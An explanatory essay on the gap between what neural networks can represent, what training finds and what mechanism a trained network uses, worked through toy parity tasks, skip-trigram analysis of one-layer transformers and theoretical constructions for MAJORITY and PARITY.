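# What neural networks learn compared with what they can represent

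## What it means to represent, learn and implement an algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An algorithm is a procedure that reaches an answer by definite steps. Researchers often say that a network "learns" a particular algorithm, for instance that it adds numbers as if by turning the hand of a clock. This can mean any of four things: the network's design allows it to compute what the algorithm computes, training finds weights that do so, one trained network gives the algorithm's answers, or that network also reaches those answers by the algorithm's own steps. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

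A very small task is enough to tell them apart: given a whole number from 0 to 9, output whether it is odd.

### A network as a family of functions

A network is a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ stands for all the weights together. The designer fixes the number of layers and how they connect, but not the values of the weights. A design therefore defines a family of functions, one for each setting of $w$, and training is a search through that family. The search starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. The loss is a single number that measures the network's errors on those examples, and the training program uses gradient descent to lower it, changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of these changes, the search stops at one setting of $w$, and so at one function in the family.

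For the odd-number task, the family can be tiny. Suppose the network has ten inputs, one per digit, so that the number 7 sets its own input to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a positive output means "odd". The output for 7 is then the weight attached to 7. Each of the ten weights can be positive or negative, so the network can label the digits in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, including "odd", "prime" and "greater than 4". The design doesn't favour any of these labellings, so the training examples have to determine which one the network learns.

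In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) points out that a trained network is useful only if it meets three separate conditions. The family of functions it can represent must contain a good one, training must find that function, and the function must also work on new data. Proving the first condition does not establish the other two.

### Three ways to tell odd from even

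The ten-weight network is a lookup table that stores one answer per digit. Two other procedures also tell odd numbers from even ones. One is to write the number in binary and check the last bit. For example, 7 is 111, so it is odd, and 6 is 110, so it is even. The other is to subtract 2 repeatedly until 0 or 1 remains, so 7 becomes 5, then 3, then 1.

All three give the same answers on the ten digits. The table has no entry for 12, but the binary rule and the subtraction program both return "even", and they agree on every other whole number too. They are still different procedures. Given 1,000,001 in binary, the binary rule inspects one digit, while the subtraction program carries out 500,000 subtractions.

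A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a way of producing that pairing, and one function usually has many. Cognitive science has used a similar distinction for decades. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these three levels to language models. A system's errors sometimes give a clue to the steps it uses. In one experiment described in the paper, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 and 17% accuracy when it was 29. A procedure that counted letters one by one should not show such a gap. Ku and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because 30 is more common in ordinary text.

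### The transformer

Much of the evidence about learned algorithms comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's parts in a way that is useful for finding algorithms. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Suppose it receives the tokens "7" and "is" and should predict "odd".

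An embedding table first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Each position in the sequence has one such vector throughout the network, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into attention weights with a formula called the softmax:

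$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

These weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average vectors computed from the earlier positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at $i$. If a head at "is" puts nearly all its weight on "7", information about the 7 reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. The other type of layer, the MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer, is a small nonlinear network that works on each position separately.

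After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. If the only tokens were "odd", with a logit of 2, and "even", with a logit of 0, then "odd" would get probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 88%, and the loss would be about 0.13 if "odd" came next. A single attention layer is enough for this example, because a rule of the form "7, later *is*, so *odd*" (a skip-trigram) uses only the current token and one earlier token.

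### Four claims

| Claim | What it asserts | For the odd-number task |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Some setting of the weights computes the algorithm's function | Weights exist that label all ten digits correctly |
| Learnability | Ordinary training on finite data reaches such a setting | Training on labelled digits arrives at such weights |
| Function | A particular trained network gives the algorithm's outputs on a stated set of inputs | This network labels 0 to 9 correctly |
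| Mechanism | That network reaches its outputs through the algorithm's intermediate steps | On input 7, this network forms 5, then 3, then 1 |

Research on mechanism claims is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Deciding when a pattern of numbers inside a network counts as "forming 5" requires its own formal definition.

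Each claim in the table supports the ones above it but does not establish the ones below it. A network that actually carries out the subtractions gives the right answers. If ordinary training produced that network, then training can reach such weights at least once, so such weights exist.

What a network can represent also depends on how its input is encoded. Suppose the number enters the network as a single quantity, $x = 7$, instead of through ten separate inputs. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, approaches a straight line far from the origin. Whole numbers alternate between odd and even, so the network's output would have to keep crossing the cutoff between the two answers, and a straight line can cross it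 at most once. With enough units, a ReLU network can fit the digits 0 to 9, but no setting of its weights is right for all whole numbers. This is consistent with the universal approximation theorems, which cover bounded ranges of input.

Training may miss suitable weights even when they exist. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding which points in a graph, a set of points joined by links, have a path between them. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can do this for graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected points, counted in links. Two layers are therefore enough for a diameter of 9. Although the capacity stayed the same, what the model learned depended on its training examples. Graphs within the limit pushed training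 towards the general algorithm, while graphs beyond it pushed training towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found the same gap when they compared seven theories of transformer ability with trained models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, because the latter tend to rest on weights constructed by hand. When the task was to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, their transformers could not fit even the training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign of an obstacle in training rather than a limit on what transformers can express. The answer in this task depends on every bit, unlike in the odd-number example, where only the last bit of the binary number matters.

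### Inputs that training did not cover

The training distribution is the set of inputs used in training and how often each one occurs. Inputs outside that set are out of distribution. The odd-number network is trained on ten digits that occur equally often, so 12 is out of distribution.

Two networks can agree completely on the training distribution and disagree beyond it. Let the input be four binary digits $b_3b_2b_1b_0$, so that 12 is 1100, and let a positive score again mean "odd". The score

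$$2b_0 - 1$$

is the last-digit rule. Compare it with

$$2b_0 - 1 + 0.9\,b_2 + 0.9\,b_3.$$

The second formula is also right on every number from 0 to 9, so both formulas have the same accuracy on those numbers. None of these numbers has $b_2$ and $b_3$ both equal to 1, and a single 0.9 is too small to raise an even number's score above zero. But 12 and 14 have both, so their score is 0.8 and the network labels them odd.

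Numbers from 16 upwards bring another problem, because they use a fifth binary digit that was always 0 in training. A weight on an input that is always 0 has no effect on the loss, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) faced the same constraint in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, so they chose a training range in which every binary digit took both values. They trained a five-layer network on the first 70% of a repeating wave and tested it on the rest. The network continued sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves of 24 cycles each when the position was written in binary, but could not fit even the training portion when the position was a single number. The square wave, which alternates between two values, is the closest of the four to oddness. The success was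 patchy, as the binary version did worse on every shape at 17 cycles, and Powell and colleagues propose no mechanism for the success. Their result concerns what training achieves with each input format.

Input format also affects what transformers learn. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained 56 of them on a calculation from the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and replaces $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$ if it is odd. Each model used a different number base. Models using bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy, while most using odd bases stayed below 80%. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, but in an odd base this depends on whether the count of odd digits is odd, which is the same bit-counting problem.

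Charton and Narayanan's base-11 model shows why a claim about what function a network computes has to specify the inputs. The model was right 37% of the time overall, but its accuracy depended on the remainder when the input, always an odd number, was divided by 16. For remainders 1, 9 and 11 it was right at least 96% of the time, and for the others less than 1%. The claim that it computes the Collatz step is therefore nearly true only for inputs with those three remainders. Charton and Narayanan also use the model's answers to infer in detail the algorithm behind its errors, which mostly does the correct calculation but repeats it the wrong number of times. Inspecting the model's internal states would be a separate test of that inference.

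Showing that training can produce a network that computes an algorithm's function does not establish what a particular trained network computes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, but they differed on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. Some networks rejected these strings, consistent with the nesting rule. Others accepted them, consistent with counting, and a small group judged by the first bracket alone. Networks with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending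 on the training settings and the random seed.

### Same answers, different steps

Models that learn the same task may still implement different algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of a few objects through up to 100 rearrangements. The models appear to have learned one of two algorithms. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that each layer doubles the length of sequence covered. The second works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the correct order by a similar pairing. Training runs that differed only in the order of their examples sometimes produced different kinds of model. Both kinds learned the task at about the training length, but those using the first algorithm generally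 stayed accurate on longer sequences than those using the second. The researchers identified each algorithm by traces it should leave in a network's internal states. They warn that these traces are necessary for the algorithm but do not prove that a network uses it.

The odd-number task shows how algorithms with different steps can give different answers. Suppose a network has four layers, each of which subtracts 2 if it can. It handles every digit correctly, since even 9 gets to 1 in four steps (7, 5, 3, 1). Given 10, it only gets down to 2 by the last layer and has no answer. Someone who knew the mechanism would expect it to fail at 10, but someone who knew only that it matches the last-digit rule on 0 to 9 would expect 10 to be as easy as 8.

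People want descriptions of networks largely to predict what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried. A description simpler than the network can match it on the inputs somebody checked and be wrong on the next one, so calling a description faithful means little without naming the test. A pattern inside a network can also predict its behavior without producing that behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could predict fairly well which bracket rule a network would follow on the unfamiliar strings, using only its attention patterns on ordinary ones. They then disabled the patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with one common type of predictive head followed the nesting rule more often after this change, so the pattern that had predicted the rule was working against it.

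## Reading an algorithm off the weights of a one-layer transformer

The direct way to support a claim about a network's mechanism is to read the algorithm from the weights, which is easiest in the smallest transformers. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers. They concluded that such a network is an ensemble of a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one, and a skip-trigram model for each attention head, which applies rules of the form "A, later B, so C". They said these rules can be obtained from the weights without running the network. The lookup tables for these models are exact, but their entries can interact through the softmax in ways that no list of skip-trigrams can express.

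### From weights to tables

Let $t_j$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$, with a 1 in the slot for that token and 0 everywhere else. Let $W_E$ be the embedding table, so that $x_j = W_E t_j$ is the token's embedding, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that produces the logits. Without an attention layer, the logits at position $i$ would be $W_U W_E t_i$, which depends only on the current token. The network could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could not use earlier words.

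An attention head computes its scores as $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Using the resulting attention weights $a_{ij}$, it adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are each the product of two of the head's weight matrices. Substituting $W_E t_j$ for $x_j$ gives the whole network, with $h$ numbering the heads:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\,\bigl(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\bigr)\, t_j$$

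$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^\top \bigl(W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\bigr)\, t_j$$

Each bracket is a square table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score between a current token and an earlier one. The OV table gives the effect of an earlier token on the logit of every possible next token when the head attends only to that earlier token. The formula leaves out position and a rescaling step called layer normalization, which Elhage and colleagues treat separately. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

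A skip-trigram combines one entry from each table. If "in" has a high QK score with "keep", and the OV table raises "mind" when a head attends to "keep", then the head implements "keep … in, so *mind*". Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found many such rules, including "Israel … K, so *nes*", where "K" and "nes" begin the word "Knesset". Much of what they found was copying, where attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. Ten of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, according to a summary measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV tables. They considered this strong evidence but not proof, since a table can score well on the measure and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

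The tables also explain some odd errors. Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table must link "keep" with both "in" and "at", and its OV table must raise both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". The same entries also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables of trained heads. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes to avoid them by adding attention terms that depend on three tokens at once.

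Elhage and colleagues justified treating the two tables separately by proposing to run the network twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second reuses them as constants. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because each token contributes a fixed amount and the contributions add up. They compared understanding the network this way to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. But the recorded weights are right only for the text that produced them. If one word changes, the softmax can change the attention paid to all the others. The paper mentions this dependence in a footnote and does not develop it.

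### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

A language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, shows why the dependence matters. The task is to predict the fourth character from the first three. If the first character is A, the answer is T after C and F after D. If it is B, the answers are reversed. Knowing only that the string contains A, or only B, C or D, leaves the probability of T at 50%. The current token is always Q, so the bigram term cannot help.

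Adding up several skip-trigrams does not help either. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the fixed amounts by which the four letters favour T over F when the current token is Q, and let $k$ be the amount contributed by Q itself. Correct predictions require

$$a + c + k > 0, \quad b + d + k > 0, \quad a + d + k < 0, \quad b + c + k < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $a + b + c + d + 2k > 0$, and adding the last two gives $a + b + c + d + 2k < 0$. No numbers satisfy both, so no set of skip-trigrams predicts all four strings, however large its weights are.

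A one-layer transformer with two heads can do it. The table gives each head's attention score from Q and what the head adds to the logits per unit of attention.

| Token | Head 1 score | Head 1 adds | Head 2 score | Head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | 10 to T | 0 | 10 to F |
| D | 0 | 10 to F | 0 | 10 to T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

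Given ACQ, head 1 has scores of −10, 0 and −10, so its attention weight on C is

$$\frac{e^0}{e^{-10} + e^0 + e^{-10}} \approx 0.9999.$$

Given BCQ, its scores are 10, 0 and −10, and the weight on C falls to

$$\frac{e^0}{e^{10} + e^0 + e^{-10}} \approx 0.00005.$$

Head 2 does the reverse, because it gives its high score to A. Each head therefore acts on only half of the strings:

| Input | Head 1's weight on C or D | Head 2's weight on C or D | Prediction |
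|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | T |
| ADQ | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | F |
| BCQ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | F |
| BDQ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | T |

If T and F are the only candidates, the right one always gets a probability above 99.99%. B's high score in head 1 increases the denominator of the softmax, which leaves almost no attention for C even though the score between Q and C never changes.

A search for skip-trigrams in these weights would be misleading. It would find "C … Q, so T" in head 1 and "C … Q, so F" in head 2, with identical scores, which suggests that they cancel. A and B determine which of the two rules applies, but neither adds to any logit, so a search for strong rules would miss them.

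Rules with two earlier tokens, such as "A, C, Q, so T", would fix this case. But the softmax denominator includes every earlier token. With enough heads and a large enough vocabulary, a one-layer transformer can also perform tasks that rules of any fixed length cannot.

### The same weights with different data

The four strings show that one-layer transformers can compute functions that sets of skip-trigrams cannot. A particular trained network might still use only skip-trigrams, but even then the weights alone would not reveal which ones.

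Suppose that a network has only Head 1, and that every string in its data begins with A. Two rules then describe the network very accurately: "C … Q, so T" and "D … Q, so F". If every string begins with B instead, the head attends to B, writes nothing, and has almost no effect on the predictions. The QK and OV tables are the same in both cases, but the data change which scores compete for attention. A token with a score of 0 gets much more attention when the other scores are −10 than when one of them is 10.

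Something similar could happen in a language model. A head might raise the logits of nouns related to those in a news article, but have little effect in computer code because it attends strongly to Python keywords that add nothing to the logits. Its tables would still contain the rules about nouns, so a person reading them would expect the rules to apply whenever the nouns appeared, even in a Python file.

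One defence of the original account is that skip-trigrams compete, much as proteins do. A protein that binds readily to a certain partner may fail to do so when another protein with a higher affinity binds to that partner first. A table of affinities is still correct, but predicting what will bind also requires knowing which proteins are present. On this view, the claim of independence applied to heads, each of which computes its own attention and adds its own output to the stream, and not to the rules inside a single head.

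This defence works for the tables because, combined with the softmax, they reproduce the network on every input, including unusual ones where a description fitted to narrow data might fail. It does not justify the claim by Elhage and colleagues that one can "simply read off skip-trigrams" from the tables. The size of a rule's effect depends on the other tokens in the text, so a list of rules with fixed strengths is a simplified description of the network.

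As of November 2026, the paper by Elhage and colleagues carries one correction, which concerns a diagram of how heads combine in a two-layer model, not skip-trigrams. In the later *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, co-author Neel Nanda still recommends the paper as a classic but warns that it somewhat overstates how fully one can understand tiny attention-only transformers. Nanda credits this point to Buck Shlegeris, a critic of the skip-trigram account.

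### Other things a single layer can do

A head can use competition for attention to count tokens as well as to switch rules on and off. Suppose its text begins with a special start marker, and only the marker and the token "A" have attention scores high enough to matter. If the marker's score is 0 and A's is 10, one A receives 99.995% of the attention, so further copies change almost nothing. If the marker's score is 5 and A's is 0, one copy receives 0.7% of the attention, two receive 1.3% and three receive 2.0%, so the head's output rises almost in proportion to the number of copies. The skip-trigram "A … B, so C" does not distinguish these two cases.

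A head can also attend more to nearby tokens, which would suit "keep … in mind", since its two parts are usually close together. It can attend to the previous token whatever the current one is, which would help after the fragment "'t", where the likely next words differ between "can't" and "don't". Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that attended mainly by position. A head might also detect the type of text from several telltale tokens, such as "return" and "yield" in Python, and make words common in that type more likely.

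For most of these behaviours, the head needs a token to attend to when no rule applies, because its attention weights must sum to one. The start marker can serve as this token, called an attention sink, if the head writes almost nothing when attending to it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that one-layer softmax models need a sink for a class of tasks in which they should respond only to a trigger. One step of the proof uses the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is exactly one. If the correct output there is zero, a model with a loss of at most $\eta$ must write a vector no longer than $\eta$ from that token. The sink therefore results from the softmax and the task together, and it appears in an OV table only as a row of near-zero entries.

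### Does training find solutions that depend on competition?

Gradient descent might not find the weights built by hand for the four strings. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer networks on a related task. In the ordinary form of that task, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced the sentence to a start marker, three names and a second marker. The third name repeats one of the first two, and the network has to output the other, so the answer is "John" for "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" for "John Mary John". Six names give $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ sequences.

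The networks had no MLP layers and used vectors of only eight numbers. With one head, the network gave about 50% probability to each of the two names in the sequence. With two heads, it reached 100% accuracy. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so this accuracy covers every input in the task but doesn't measure generalization. The result does show that ordinary training can find the solution.

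Adhikari likens the result to Shlegeris's argument that one-layer transformers can represent more than skip-grams, saying that a skip-gram model cannot do this task. That depends on whether the rules may refer to position. If they may not, and they treat all names alike, each extra copy of a name shifts its logit by the same amount. The logit of a name that occurs once is then always midway between those of a name that occurs twice and one that is absent, so it can never be the highest. If the rules may refer to position, they can solve the task by adding 5 to the logit of each of the first two names and subtracting 10 from that of the third. In "John Mary Mary", John ends with 5, Mary with −5 and every absent name with 0. The four-string task has no such solution even with positions, so it is the stronger demonstration.

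The positional sum also explains why a single head performs poorly. Attention weights are never negative, and a head uses one OV table at every position, so it cannot raise a name in the first position and lower the same name in the third. Two heads can divide these tasks, and Adhikari found that they roughly did. The first head's output mostly supported both names, while the second's mostly favoured the correct name over the incorrect one but also supported both to some extent. When Adhikari trained the two-head design without positional information, accuracy fell to about 70%.

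Adhikari reports, however, that the second head divided its attention between the third name and whichever of the first two names was the correct answer. In a one-layer network, this cannot be true for each pair of names taken separately. The attention scores of the first two names do not depend on the third, so a head that gives John more weight than Mary in "John Mary Mary" must do so by the same ratio in "John Mary John".

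The reported pattern can still appear as an average. Suppose the head ranks the six names and attends to the highest-ranked name present, choosing the third position if that name occurs twice. In "John Mary Mary", it would attend to the first position if John ranks higher and to the third if Mary does. Averaged over all 60 sequences, the third position would get half of the attention and the first two a quarter each, which is close to the averages Adhikari gives. If the head works this way, training produced a solution that relies on competition for attention, although the task could be done without it. The attention weights for individual pairs of names would show whether it does.

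### A toy task that researchers misread

Thinking in skip-trigrams can also mislead researchers about networks trained on skip-trigrams. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan described small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. All the rules in a set shared their first token, for example "0 … 1, so 4" and "0 … 2, so 5". A single head seems unable to implement both rules, because it can attend to 0 from either 1 or 2, but its OV table then writes the same output in both cases.

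When there were more rules than heads, the trained networks spread each rule over at least two heads, although one might expect each rule to need its own head. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which a network stores more items than it has separate components by letting the items overlap. They suggested that superposition happens in attention heads much as it does in other parts of a network.

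Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that they had not understood the algorithm at the time. After studying a simpler network, they found that two heads are enough for many of these rules. The first head attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit of the token that would complete the rule, so 1 raises the logit of 4 and 2 raises the logit of 5, whether or not a 0 came earlier. If there is an earlier 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

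| Input | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | raises 4 | nothing | 4 is likely |
| 0 … 2 | raises 5 | nothing | 5 is likely |
| 1, with no earlier 0 | raises 4 | lowers 4 equally | no preference |

The network's outputs match a list of skip-trigrams, so the claim about its function is correct. The mechanism is different, because neither head has an OV entry from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 5. The token 0 matters only because it draws the second head's attention away from the current token, as B does in the four-string example. Counting one head per rule made it seem that the network had too few heads, but two were sufficient.

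The clean version is an idealization. According to Anthropic, each trained head handled its own subset of the rules rather than a single role. The three researchers were also no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their original example.

### Evidence from GPT-2

These toy networks don't show how often competition matters in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for competition in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 has many layers, but the heads in its first layer read the token embeddings directly, as in a one-layer transformer.

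The researchers first broke each head's output into features, patterns that are active on some inputs and zero on most others. To find them, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. They then searched the QK and OV weights for rules to predict when each feature is active. One feature in the first layer followed an ordinary skip-gram rule and was active mainly on "then" after an earlier "If".

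About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly lenient. For each feature, it used the 100 passages with the highest activation and 100 random passages with zero activation. Random passages will rarely include near misses, such as a passage that matches a rule but in which another token keeps the feature inactive.

Friedman and colleagues searched separately for distractors, tokens that attract more attention than the token in the rule and push the feature's activation down. One feature was active on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" drew attention away and suppressed it. The paper gives several figures for the share of features with distractors, from over a fourth of those in the first layer to a majority of those with a skip-gram rule.

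Competition found in the weights might rarely have any effect in practice, so the researchers also changed the inputs. They took passages that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of its distractor to the start. The feature's average activation fell as they added copies. They also found first-layer features that respond to counts, including one that tended to be more active when the word "games" had appeared several times.

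In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. A list of skip-grams can therefore do well on typical text and still be wrong when the distractor appears.

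## Proofs of what a transformer can compute

The hand-built network that predicts ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT proves a capacity claim, but only about four strings. Theorists prove similar claims about whole tasks, such as finding the more common bit in a string of any length, and also prove that some tasks are impossible. The theorems take three main forms, which differ in the order of "for every" and "there is".

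| Theorem | Form |
|---|---|
| Universal approximation | For every function $f$ and every error $\varepsilon$, there is a network within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on every allowed input |
| Construction | There is a network that is right for every length $n$ and every string of that length |
| Upper bound | For every network in a class, there is a length $n$ and a string on which it is wrong |

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the universal approximation theorem of 1989 as a mathematical assurance that neural networks could represent any continuous function. The theorem allows a different network for each function, of any size. For functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of $n$ bits, a simple proof builds a network with one hidden unit for each string assigned 1. The unit $\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$, for example, outputs 1 on 101 and 0 on the other seven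 strings of three bits. This method needs $2^{99}$ hidden units, about $6 \times 10^{29}$, to test whether a string of 100 bits has an odd number of ones.

Far smaller networks can compute parity. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) reviews a design from 1986 that needs only $n$ hidden units for strings of $n$ bits. Unit $j$ switches on if the string has at least $j$ ones, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. But each network works for only one string length, so a network built for 100 bits has no input for a 101st. The universal approximation proof for transformers also fixes the string length, and the number of layers it uses grows exponentially with that length.

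A construction proves that a single network, with one set of weights, can perform a task at every input length. This is closer to what people usually mean by an algorithm than a different network for each length would be. An upper bound proves the negation, that every network fails at some length.

Universal approximation theorems and constructions do not address training, including how many examples it would need. An upper bound, however, constrains training, because no amount of data can produce weights that do not exist. But the bound guarantees an error only at some input length, which may be far greater than any people use.

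### MAJORITY with one head

The MAJORITY task is to output 1 if more than half of the bits in a string are 1. One attention head can do it. If $W_{QK}$ is zero, every attention score is zero, and the softmax gives each of the $n$ positions the same weight, $1/n$. If the head also copies each bit's value, it computes the average bit. For 10110 the average is

$$\frac{1+0+1+1+0}{5} = 0.6,$$

and subtracting one half leaves 0.1, which is positive, so the answer is 1. For 00110 the average is 0.4, the result is −0.1, and the answer is 0. The same weights work for 7 bits or 7,000, because the softmax divides by the length automatically.

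A string of even length can have equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which gives a score of exactly zero. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, handle these ties by subtracting a further $1/(2n)$. They supply this number through the position encoding, a vector added to each token's embedding to mark its position. At odd lengths their correction is slightly too large. For example, 10110 would score $0.6 - 0.5 - 0.1 = 0$. Subtracting $1/(4n)$ instead works at every length.

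The score for a close vote gets smaller as strings get longer. With 501 ones among 1,001 bits, the average exceeds one half by only 0.0005.

### PARITY with two layers

Chiang and Cholak wrote out the weights of a transformer that computes PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. It works at every input length and uses two layers and nine numbers per position. The model produces its answer at a special token in position 0, so an input of $n-1$ bits takes up $n$ positions. The encoding of position $i$ contains the fraction $i/n$ and a sign that is positive for even $i$ and negative for odd $i$.

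1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions, as in MAJORITY, and so writes $k/n$ everywhere. It also writes $1/n$, which it gets from the special token.
2. The MLP at each position compares $k/n$ with $i/n$. It computes
$$\frac{\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)}{n},$$
which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, two heads at position 0 look for this mark. One attends more to odd positions and adds what it reads, and the other attends more to even positions and subtracts what it reads. The total is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.

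For 10110 there are six positions and three ones, so the MLP marks position 3. Since 3 is odd, the total is positive.

The network turns a bit-counting problem into a question about one position, whose encoding already contains the answer. When $n$ is even, the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. With $c = 1$ and $n = 6$, the score for 10110 is about 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 51.1% for "odd". At $n = 100$ the network gives the right answer a probability of 50.004%, and at $n = 1{,}000$ about 50.00004%. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it classified them all correctly.

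Each of the two averages contributes a factor of about $1/n$ to the margin. Some shrinkage is unavoidable in transformers of this kind. Michael Hahn proved that changing one input symbol changes the output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, provided that the parts between the attention layers respond smoothly to their inputs. In PARITY, changing any one bit reverses the correct answer. Two strings that differ in one bit therefore need scores on opposite sides of zero, but their scores can differ by at most about $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the network's loss can therefore approach that of random guessing even if it classifies every string correctly.

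Layer normalization can, in theory, keep the margin from shrinking as inputs get longer. It divides a vector by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant added to prevent division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is exactly zero, the division can enlarge even the tiniest score to a standard size, and Chiang and Cholak proved that the loss can then be made arbitrarily low at every length. Real implementations always use a positive $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, normalization can enlarge a score by at most a factor of about 316, so the margin starts to shrink again at some length.

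The fraction $i/n$ is also unusual in a position encoding, because a model that reads from left to right does not have the total length in advance. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence with three layers, but every position must be able to attend to the whole string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use four layers, and their construction does not need the total length, access to the whole string from every position, or layer normalization.

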